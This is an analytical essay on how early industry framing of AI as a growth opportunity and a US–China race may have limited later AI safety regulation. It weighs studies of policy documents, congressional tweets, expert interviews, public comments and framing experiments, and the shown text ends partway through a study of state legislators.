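# How early industry framing constrains later AI safety regulation

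## What framing is, and how it could limit later rules

AI safety regulation consists of laws and official rules meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether from accidents, misuse or systems that act against their operators' wishes. Companies that build a new technology often describe it to legislators before anyone drafts a safety rule for it. Critics of the AI industry argue that companies presented AI as a source of prosperity and a contest with China, and that legislators who accepted this picture later had less room for safety rules. Their argument depends on two ideas from the social sciences, framing and the tendency of early political choices to become hard to undo.

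Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing an issue as picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable to promote a particular understanding. A full frame includes a definition of the problem (who is doing what, with what harms and benefits), its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, when journalists singled out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

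Debates over AI law draw mainly on three frames. In the growth frame, AI is chiefly a source of productivity, jobs and investment, so the problem is slow adoption. In the race frame, AI is a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, and the danger is falling behind. In the safety frame, AI is a source of harm that rules should prevent.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and hardly any of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore gave the idea little space, few members of the public took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A safety rule could lose in the same way, without anyone arguing against it. But Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does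 not prove that it influenced anybody, since readers have their own beliefs. Experiments show that a change of wording can reverse people's choices, but choices in a laboratory are very different from votes in a legislature.

### From a frame to the official agenda

Officials can attend to only a few of the problems that people bring them, and agenda-setting is the process by which some problems and solutions receive their attention and others do not. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described it as the meeting of three streams, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. The first is conditions that people have come to see as problems, the second is proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and the third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a period in which a recognised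 problem, a workable solution and the political will to act coincide. A disaster or a change of government can open one. Most windows close quickly, so a solution that nobody has prepared in advance is unlikely to be adopted before they do.

A frame could interfere with each stream. Legislators who think the problem with AI is slow adoption may see a report of a dangerous chatbot answer as one customer's bad experience. They may also see no reason to pay for research into testing methods, and then have nothing workable to enact when a disaster comes. A party leader may come to see a vote for a safety rule as a vote against jobs.

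Signé stresses that many issues reach the official agenda but never become law, because coalition-building and bargaining over the final text bring in other people with other interests. An early frame might therefore keep a measure off the agenda or help its opponents vote it down.

There is some evidence that framing affects which public concerns legislators respond to. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in the US Congress, but only when the public was discussing the economic side of AI. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics. This could be because members of Congress already saw AI as an economic issue, or because they respond to signals that match priorities they hold for other reasons. Signé leans toward the second explanation.

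Kingdon's scheme is better for identifying where a frame might influence policy than for proving that it did. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the scheme, and they repeat an old complaint that researchers in this field use the same terms but define them differently.

### Why an early frame might last

A frame can limit rules made years later only if legislators can't easily drop it when someone offers a better one. Path dependence is the usual name for what might make it hard to drop. Many writers use the phrase loosely to mean that history matters, but Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower sense, in which each step along one course makes it harder to switch to an alternative that was once equally available.

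Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the proportions always settle, and the early draws have the most influence on where they settle. Drawing red first raises the red share from a half to two-thirds, while drawing red when the urn already holds a thousand balls raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By this analogy, companies that reach legislators first have more influence on the eventual rules than those that arrive later.

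Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such processes. Laws bind even the people who dislike them, who cannot switch to an alternative as they could in a market. People in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour. Politicians face the drawbacks of changing course immediately, while the benefits often arrive after they have left office. Beliefs can also become hard to change, because people facing a complicated subject tend to keep information that fits what they already think and discard the rest.

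Pierson allows that governments can sometimes force a jump from one path to another, as Britain's did when it enacted a shift to metric units. That switch was fairly easy because the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once. The exception matters for AI because a statute that firms have built their business around is harder to abandon than a general enthusiasm for the technology. How long a frame lasts should therefore depend on the laws and administrative arrangements it has produced.

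### The claim and its yardstick

Put together, these ideas yield a claim with three links:

1. The industry's frame prevails early, so that legislators and officials use it as well as companies.
2. Something durable stores it.
3. A safety measure that would otherwise have passed then fails, or costs more to pass.

The claim is true only if all three links hold. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the claim has about a one in three chance.

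Early framing could have lasting effects in several ways. It could shape the opinions of voters and legislators, or influence which committee, agency, court or level of government has authority over the issue. It could place the burden of proof on those who want a rule, so that they must show harm first. A higher level of government may bar lower ones from making stricter rules, which lawyers call preemption. Officials may have to judge every proposed rule by methods that count some effects more readily than others. Or an early law may exempt products already on the market, giving the firms that benefit a reason to defend the exemption.

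Most of the direct evidence on AI concerns the first link, and it is suggestive at best. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned direct advocacy to officials. These are the impressions of informed observers, none of them from companies. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is desirable, because companies have knowledge that regulators need.

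In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted arguments in 100 news articles. The idea that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 per cent, complaints about red tape in 15 per cent and appeals to competitiveness in 12 per cent. But 25 of the articles were deliberately chosen because they covered regulation and industry influence. In the other 75, all from Reuters, the shares were 13, 11 and 8 per cent. The arguments clearly circulate, but Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show any effect on regulatory outcomes.

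The third link needs a fixed list of rules, since otherwise any disappointing law could count as a confirmation. Six safety measures can serve:

- **Published safety plans:** a company must state publicly how it will assess and limit the dangers of its models.
- **Incident reporting:** it must tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong.
- **Outside audits:** independent examiners check whether the company does what it has promised.
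- **Testing before release:** the company must look for specified dangers before customers get the model.
- **Liability for harm:** people whom a model injures can recover damages from its maker.
- **Official power to block a model:** an authority can forbid or halt a release.

The measures differ in how much control they take from a company. A firm that publishes a plan still makes every decision itself, while an authority with blocking power can overrule the firm. If early framing narrows the range of measures considered, milder measures should survive more often than stronger ones, though ordinary lobbying would produce the same pattern.

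### One bill under three frames

Suppose a bill requires companies that make the most capable AI models to test, before release, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The companies must send the results to an agency, and the work takes eight weeks. These facts are the same for everyone who debates the bill.

| Frame | Costs that stand out | Benefits that stand out | Easily overlooked |
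|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Eight weeks of lost sales; fees that weigh most on small firms; investment that goes abroad | More trust among buyers, and so faster adoption | Harm to people who never use the product |
| Race | Eight weeks of lead lost to a rival country; test results that spies might steal | Early discovery of weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit | Accidents that would hurt every country alike |
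| Safety | Dangers that poor tests miss, and the false confidence that follows | Attacks and accidents prevented; an official record of what models can do | Patients and businesses that gain from an earlier release |

The eight weeks seem like a large loss to people who think in terms of growth or a race. The delay is certain and has a date, and the firms it affects can say how much money they will lose. The benefit is a lower probability of an event that may never happen, and nobody can identify in advance the people it would protect. A legislator who hears mainly about the delay could oppose the bill in good faith.

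Neither of the industry's frames strictly requires opposition to safety rules. Someone who worries about sales might welcome tests that reassure hospitals and banks, and someone who worries about China might want the government to examine every powerful model for military uses. But American politicians have often used these concerns to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a Senate hearing that year by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz presents Chinese competition as the problem, innovation as the remedy and regulation as a threat to that remedy. The race frame might still leave room for a law under which a security agency tests models and keeps the results secret. An early frame could therefore affect what a safety measure requires as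 well as its chances of passing.

### Other reasons a safety measure might fail

Suppose the bill fails. Signé's review lists several conditions that favour adoption: a technically feasible proposal, a sympathetic national mood, a governing party that regards the issue as its own, and little organised opposition. If any of these was missing, the bill might have failed regardless of how companies had framed the issue years before.

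Money and access are the obvious alternative explanation for industry's influence. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted on a bill to let American retailers buy medicines from countries where the same drugs cost less. It never became law. *Corporate practices and health* (Madureira Lima and Galea, 2018) reports that donations from drug companies explained the votes better than any other factor. If AI companies won in the same way, framing hardly mattered, and lobbyists would have found other arguments without the growth frame. This explanation would be stronger if votes tracked donations under every frame, and weaker if votes shifted with the prevailing frame while spending held steady or rose.

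The money and framing explanations overlap because companies also spend money promoting frames. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and fund both lobbying and research. Heavy spending is therefore compatible with a framing effect, although under the money explanation the frame added nothing to the effect of the spending.

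Perhaps, though, voters already wanted growth and legislators listened to them. Polls from before the companies' campaigns should then show it, and legislators should take their own voters' positions. If pro-growth opinion appears only after the campaigns, framing becomes a more plausible explanation. If voters favoured the measure and the legislature rejected it anyway, that would rule out both voter demand and any version of the claim in which the frame persists in public opinion. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. That fits badly with a public impatient for growth, although people who tell pollsters they want regulation may not vote on it.

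Elections also change who makes the decisions. If the measure failed because party control changed, votes should divide along party lines, and members who served before and after the change should mostly have kept their positions. If framing caused the failure, members of both parties should use the same vocabulary, and individual members should change sides even when party control stays the same. Comparing legislatures that the same party controls in different places can help distinguish these explanations, provided the party has not adopted the same frame everywhere.

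A measure may also fail because nobody yet knows how to carry it out. Of the six listed measures, incident reporting needs little new science, whereas testing for dangerous abilities needs methods that researchers are still developing. If the easy measures pass and the hard ones fail, lack of readiness is probably a better explanation than framing. If easy measures also fail, or opponents keep objecting after the methods improve, that explanation is weaker. But framing could itself cause the lack of readiness that later seems to explain a defeat, because legislators who see no danger will not fund research into detecting it.

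Official documents can help to separate these explanations. Committee reports, veto messages and impact assessments (official estimates of a proposed rule's costs and benefits) may show whether decision-makers counted the harms a rule would prevent or only the delay it would cause. Even these can mislead, because a politician who decided for other reasons will still give a respectable argument in writing. Madureira Lima and Galea, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, distinguish power over decisions from the power to keep an issue from arising. The second kind is the hardest to study because it leaves no documents. When nobody introduces a bill, there is no vote to analyse, and the only available test is a comparison with a similar place where somebody did.

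## How AI came to be framed as a source of growth and a national race

Governments treated new technology as a source of economic growth long before AI companies lobbied them. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, traces this view to the 1950s and 1960s, when technology policy became a separate field and officials tied it to productivity and national competitiveness. Governments also feared falling behind rival countries. The United States invested heavily after the Soviet Union's early successes in space and again in the 1980s, when Japan seemed to be pulling ahead. European governments have worried in turn about the United States, Japan and China. Officials who began writing AI strategies around 2016 could therefore draw on both the growth frame and the race frame.

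### The first national strategies

Ulnicane examined 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the European Union and the United States. Many of these organisations promised growth, and some gave a figure. The Executive Office of the US President reported in 2016 that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035 in the countries studied. A British parliamentary group repeated an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the national economy by 2034. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, warned that European industry "cannot miss the train".

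Given this view of AI, the reports called for public research funding, more skilled workers and, in one British case, tax reform to keep the country competitive. They usually treated regulation as a burden. The main exception was the Commission, which presented strong ethical and legal rules as a way to set Europe apart from its competitors.

Many authors also predicted that AI would help to treat chronic diseases, reduce road deaths and fight climate change. Ulnicane calls this the societal challenges frame and finds it alongside the growth frame, with hardly any discussion of whether the two aims might conflict. Unlike the safety frame, it concerns the good that AI might do, and it gave officials another reason to want AI in use quickly.

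Ulnicane looked for common themes without counting how often each appeared, and left out pure ethics guidelines, where warnings about AI are presumably most frequent. The study therefore shows that the growth frame was widespread in the first AI strategies, but not that it outweighed concern about harm. It also weakens the idea that companies persuaded governments to adopt the frame. Consultancies such as Accenture published some of the documents, but officials used the same language, and their predecessors had described other technologies that way for half a century.

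### How the race with China entered the debate

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and a think tank put the contest on a par with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

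Whereas Altman wanted funding, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, used the race in 2018 as an argument against regulation. He was testifying to the US Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", who worked under different rules. The hearing concerned harm that Facebook had allowed to its users, but the race framing made rules that might prevent such harm look like the danger.

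Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the Pentagon, made the same appeal, urging it to spend more to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also gave the race frame official standing in 2021. The commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the people behind the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China.

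Politicians and companies have since used the race frame to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted trade to win the race. In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for tighter export controls, while the chip maker Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The race frame is thus compatible with a good deal of government intervention, but it leaves less room for the idea that the United States and China might both gain from common rules. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American government's talk of a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue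 for safety rules there.

Transformer's article makes a case that companies overstated the race for their own benefit, and Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic. The article points out that China's most comprehensive AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. But China did announce the 2030 goal, and its latest five-year plan includes exploring paths to general AI. So the rivalry is real, though the two countries may not be racing towards the same thing. The order of events doesn't show who persuaded whom, since defence officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

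### Growth and ethics in federal documents

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, measured how common the frames were in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had gathered on AI.gov as its key strategic papers on AI. Most came from the executive branch, and they ranged from budgets to technical reports. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and marked the problems, remedies and frames in each paragraph. Schiff's innovation frame is close to the growth frame, and the geopolitics frame is close to the race frame. The ethics frame is much broader than the safety frame because it also covers privacy, bias, inequality and human rights.

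Growth appeared in 59 of the 63 documents, ethics in 57 and the race in 37. But Schiff also recorded which frame came up most often in each document. Growth led in 40, ethics in 12 and the race in four, while no frame led in the remaining seven. The race frame was therefore still secondary in official papers during the years when Zuckerberg and the defence companies were promoting it.

Ethics often appeared as a means to growth. The Department of Commerce said in 2020 that suspicions of bias in an AI system "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". This reasoning gives officials grounds to support a safety rule, but only as far as the rule makes customers more willing to buy. It gives them much weaker grounds to act on harm to people who never use the product.

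The proposed remedies focused more on growth than the general statements did. The most common "problem" in the documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Four remedies made up 53 per cent of those Schiff coded: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research to increase adoption, access to data, and training for technical workers. Only 10 documents cited scandals, disasters or protests, which in Kingdon's account can open a policy window, although newspapers had reported wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. Forty documents cited events such as technical breakthroughs or military developments.

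Schiff was the only coder, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have classified the paragraphs the same way, and the government chose which documents to put on the website. Schiff also considers explanations other than a preference for growth. Broad reforms may have gone beyond what American policymakers would accept, and some remedies were not ready. In 2019 the Commerce Department reported wide agreement that ethics should influence technical standards, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". The growth frame did not keep remedies resembling some of the six safety measures off the agenda, including risk assessment, monitoring and reporting, although they received less attention than research and training.

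### What Congress and the public tweeted

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared what members of Congress, who make federal law, posted about AI on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019 with public tweets that used the hashtag #AI and with *New York Times* articles. A message counted towards a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, so one message could count towards several frames or none.

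| Source, 2017–2019 | All on AI | Growth | Race | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) | 242,804 (5%) |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) | 413 (28%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) | 3,921 (68%) |

The rows are hard to compare with one another because articles are longer than tweets and so more likely to contain a listed word. Within the row for Congress, ethics and growth are nearly equal, which is the best evidence against the view that the growth frame had excluded other ways of seeing AI.

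The totals don't show how the frames' shares changed over time. The growth frame appeared in 20 to 50 per cent of Congress's AI tweets each week from the start. The ethics frame rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking growth, while the race frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. If the path dependence that Pierson describes applied to legislators' vocabulary, growth's early lead should have made it much harder for ethics to catch up.

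But a tweet commits nobody to a policy, and Congress said little about AI, since the 1,477 messages amount to fewer than three per seat over three years. A tweet about biased hiring software also counts as ethics, so the near tie probably overstates the attention to preventing accidents or misuse. Schiff's two studies suggest that up to 2020 the growth frame dominated the executive branch's proposals, while officials and legislators expressed concern about harm nearly as often as they talked about growth.

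The finding in Signé's review that the public led Congress only on the economic side of AI comes from the same study. Schiff totalled the messages by week and estimated how Congress's output changed when the public's rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. Congress then posted about one and a half more AI tweets that week, 22 per cent above its usual level. Tweets about growth rose by 20 per cent. Tweets about ethics rose by 13 per cent and tweets about the race by 4 per cent, but neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. Congress had very little effect on the public, about 2 per cent. A second model, which included the newspaper and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, produced the same pattern.

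Politicians may listen only to messages they already agree with. Schiff suggests another possibility, that the people who tweet about AI may care more about innovation. There were almost four growth tweets for every ethics tweet, which supports this explanation. Members of Congress may have relied on military and foreign policy experts in framing AI as a race. If so, they got that frame from officials and companies, with little influence from voters.

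Schiff's study is better evidence that legislators responded to talk of growth than that they ignored talk of ethics. The estimates for the two are not far apart. Congress posted only about two tweets on ethics in a typical week, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, and an association as large as the one Schiff found would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if there were no real link. Schiff also warns that none of the estimates proves cause, since an outside event can prompt both the public and Congress to talk.

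### Companies and the safety frame

The safety frame became prominent in its own right in 2023, after Schiff's data end, and some of the companies that build the most capable models helped to promote it. Altman told a Senate hearing that year that regulation was "essential". Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November, and official safety institutes in Britain and the United States began to work with the companies on testing. The industry was therefore supplying at least three frames at once, and a legislator could have taken the case for strict rules from the same people who were asking for investment.

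Critics think that this served the companies too. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, argues that talk of human extinction drew attention from the enforcement of existing laws and from harms that were already happening, such as discrimination by faulty AI systems. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point on the sidelines of the British summit, saying there were "additional threats that also demand our action". The institute also argues that nearly all of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry, so it brought officials closer to the companies without binding anyone. It notes that fifteen months after Altman's testimony, OpenAI was lobbying against a safety provision that the institute considers minor. When California legislators proposed a binding law in 2024, much of the industry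 opposed it, and Anthropic offered only hedged support.

The second complaint is better supported because it compares what companies said about regulation with what they did when faced with a specific bill. Altman may have changed his mind or wanted different rules, but either way the safety frame did not commit OpenAI to a particular safety measure. The complaint about lost attention is harder to establish because the institute gives examples but does not measure how much attention present harms would otherwise have received. Frames also do not always compete for a fixed amount of attention. Between 2017 and 2019, the ethics frame and the race frame each appeared in a growing share of Congress's tweets about AI, which was possible because one tweet could contain both.

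Stone's talk *How advocates for safer and equitable AI are losing the framing war* (2024) criticises the language of safety campaigners, drawing on a 300,000-word sample from politicians, officials, companies, academics, campaigners and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Stone found that industry speakers used racing metaphors very consistently, while campaigners and academics switched between many different images. When campaigners described AI in terms of war, they rarely named an enemy. Stone thinks the public assumed the enemy was a foreign country, which made a national champion sound attractive. The talk outlines its method only briefly, so this explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. Racing metaphors also don't always describe a race between nations. One of Stone's examples is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about companies racing one another,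 which he used to call for regular tests.

### What insiders say about agenda-setting

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, because public documents and tweets leave out private meetings. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel of influence. The experts said that companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, and presented safety and innovation as opposites. Some described subtler methods, such as running workshops on which harms deserved attention and publishing voluntary safety policies, which some experts feared would become the starting point for any law. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military on the basis of the military's own statistics.

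Interviews of this kind are good at showing how influence works in settings that leave no public record, but much worse at showing how often it happens or whether it changes a decision. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a prepared table of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so the figure of 15 partly reflects the options in the table. The researchers found interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, not at random. Fifteen experts who follow the same debates may also have formed their opinions from the same few episodes. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

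### What companies asked for in 2025

In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited public comments on the plan and received 10,068. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by type of sender and by outlook, and read 45 of them closely. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from the largest technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what they call civil society.

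The sorting is too rough to show how common each frame was. The civil society group includes private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. In a trial, two models assigned the same outlook to only about 85 per cent of comments. The researchers also told the model to treat "compete with China" as typical of people who want faster development, and to label any emphasis on American leadership in a global race as a national security outlook. Both categories therefore mix the growth and race frames.

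Almost every company in the close reading agreed that the United States should stay ahead in AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comment, by Transformer's count, and cited the need to beat it as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the federal government to override, or preempt, state AI laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed rules based on what it called "speculative fear".

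But the government had invited companies to comment on a plan whose declared purpose was American leadership, so they had every reason to answer in the same language. Because officials were already using the frame, the comments are not evidence that companies persuaded them to adopt it. The plan, published that summer, opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Many members of the public had written in quite different terms. In 463 civil society comments that contained no detailed policy proposals, Carvão and colleagues found deep distrust of AI, above all anger at the use of artists' and writers' work without permission.

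The companies differed over how much regulation they could accept. Microsoft and IBM argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and supported documentation and risk assessment, preferably voluntary. Investors objected even to some of these. True Ventures called state requirements for assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the notable exception among the large companies in asking for a legal duty to test models if there was evidence that they posed critical risks to national security. It also warned that the theft of a single advanced model could "collapse the export control regime".

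Anthropic was thus using the language of a national race to ask for one of the six safety measures, testing before release. This argument might win over legislators who would otherwise see any test as a delay, but it also narrows the purpose of testing. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, asked the White House for legally enforceable audits of bias in systems that affect jobs, loans and housing. The national security argument for testing would not require companies to look for such bias.

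## Whether a frame lasts in the minds of voters and legislators

The simplest way an early frame can limit later rules is if people keep believing it. Voters and legislators who first heard of AI as a source of jobs, or as a race with China, may have formed an opinion then and judged every later proposal by it. Political scientists have tested whether early frames persist by giving people opposing arguments in different orders and seeing which they end up agreeing with.

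### Whether the first argument or the latest one wins

In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on two American issues, the Patriot Act (a surveillance law) and limits on urban sprawl. In the sprawl experiment, some participants read that limits would preserve open space. When they later read that limits would make housing more expensive, they came to oppose the limits. Participants usually sided with the latest argument, because the effect of the earlier one had faded within days or weeks. This pattern was weaker for the Patriot Act, and people who formed a strong opinion when they read the first argument tended to keep it.

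If opinion about AI behaves like this, reaching legislators first helps very little, and whoever speaks to them last before a vote has the advantage.

But participants in experiments like these hear nothing more about the subject between the two arguments, while real campaigns continue during those weeks. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) tested what happens when people keep hearing about it. The study recruited 547 students and local residents at Northwestern University for four weekly sessions in the winter of 2010–11, some months after Congress passed a major health care law. It asked whether the government should insure everybody. Some news articles argued that universal insurance would cost too much, and others that it would reduce inequality. In an earlier trial, people rated the two arguments about equally effective.

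Most participants read two articles making one argument in the first session and two making the opposite argument in the last. In the sessions between, some read about unrelated subjects, such as college football and 3-D films. Others read four more articles per session that repeated the first argument. The rest had 15 minutes per session with a website of 35 articles, including four on each side of the argument, and could read any or none of them. The table gives average support for government insurance on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more support.

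| Sessions in between | Inequality first, cost last | Cost first, inequality last |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43, then 4.47 | 3.75, then 5.35 |
| First argument repeated | 5.63, then 5.40 | 3.50, then 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56, then 5.19 | 3.74, then 3.95 |

People who read nothing about health care stayed at about 4.9 throughout. In the top row, both groups swung to the argument they had read last, as in Chong and Druckman's result. In the other rows, people hardly moved. About three-quarters of the initial gap between the two groups remained when the first argument was repeated, and about two-thirds remained when people chose for themselves what to read.

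The free-choice group held on to the first argument because of what they chose to read. In each session they read, on average, about one more article on the side they had seen first than on the other. Repetition and free choice both made people more certain of their opinions. These participants also rated the closing articles less effective, and fewer of them left an email address for more information about health care. Opinions on related subjects changed too, as people who had read about cost became less favourable to immigration and higher taxes, although no article they had to read dealt with either.

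The cost argument lasted better than the inequality argument. Among people who chose their own reading, those who began with cost finished one point below people who had read nothing on health care. Those who began with inequality finished only a quarter of a point above them, which Druckman and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. The difference is relevant here because opponents of AI rules also argue from cost, but each of these groups had only about 44 members.

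Legislators may be in a similar position to the people who heard the first argument repeatedly. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies regularly warned policymakers about losing to China. But legislators also hear from campaigners and civil servants, and participants who read both arguments at the start and again in later sessions ended up no closer to either side.

Three weeks is also very short compared with the years between the first AI strategies and the first serious AI safety bills. Druckman and colleagues suspect that their result depends on people caring about the subject, and during their study nearly one American in ten named health care as the country's most important problem. Few people paid that much attention to AI policy between 2016 and 2020, when governments were writing strategies about growth, so most of the public probably never formed an opinion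 firm enough to last. The first argument about AI regulation that many voters noticed may have been a warning, since the safety frame was prominent by the time chatbots became popular.

### How much framing usually changes

Most framing experiments measure opinions immediately after people have read something, when the effects should be largest. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political issues and found a medium-sized effect on attitudes and emotions, roughly half a standard deviation by the usual rule of thumb in psychology. The effect was small in more realistic studies, where participants saw competing frames, and the effect on behavior was negligible.

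A contested AI bill nearly always brings out competing frames, so the small effect found when people hear both sides is the more relevant one for a legislature. And if frames barely change behaviour, a voter who has absorbed the growth frame may not write to a representative or vote any differently because of it. Effects on legislators are harder to study because experimenters can hardly ever assign them to hear one argument or another before they vote on a bill.

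Framing effects also vary widely around the average. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on subjects such as pensions and welfare, reports that about 30 per cent of studies found clear effects, 9 per cent found none, and most of the rest had mixed results. In one study, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 38.3 to 33.4 per cent after people read that pensions needed reform. In another, 70 per cent of respondents changed their opinion of a universal basic income, but only after learning how it was likely to affect poverty and their own household's income. This is closer to giving people new information than to changing the emphasis. A company that gives legislators a figure for lost jobs may likewise persuade them more than one that only talks about jobs in general.

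Rules on online speech are a closer comparison with AI rules, since both involve government decisions about how far to restrain technology companies. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* tested the effect of giving people a text that defended free speech, one that favoured government regulation or a neutral one before showing them hateful posts. Both slanted texts made the posts seem slightly less offensive, by about 0.03 points on the rating scale. They had almost no effect on what people wanted done about the posts. Only one such effect, from the free speech text in the American sample, was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

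### Experiments on AI policy

The race frame has had a direct test, though an old one. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment in which Americans first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a senior security official urged heavy American investment to stay ahead of China;
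- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking was quoted on using AI for the good of all people, alongside the same warning about war.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

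On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The security official's appeal did not measurably change agreement with either. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, and was the only message that noticeably changed opinion. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the article quoting Hawking described the same danger and had no such effect, and testing three messages against two statements gave six chances for an effect to appear by chance.

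The experiment also can't measure the effect of the race frame, because all participants, including those who saw no article, had read that a race was beginning. It shows only that a further appeal to beat China added nothing. The near-zero correlation (−0.05) between answers to the two statements may be more useful. Many people saw no conflict between competing with China and agreeing safety standards with it. So if the race frame drove cooperation out of official debate, it had not done the same to public opinion by then.

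Legislators matter more than the public for this question, but researchers seldom get to experiment on them. Daniel Schiff, who also carried out the study of congressional tweets, ran such an experiment with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021. They sent each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to an online seminar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others offered factual information with a fact sheet, and the email to a comparison group included only a basic description of the think tank.

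Legislators who received a story were 30 per cent more likely than the comparison group to engage, which meant clicking on the material, clicking to register for the seminar or attending it. Factual emails were equally effective. In both parties, emails about economic and geopolitical matters drew no more engagement than emails about social and ethical ones. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were significantly more likely to respond.

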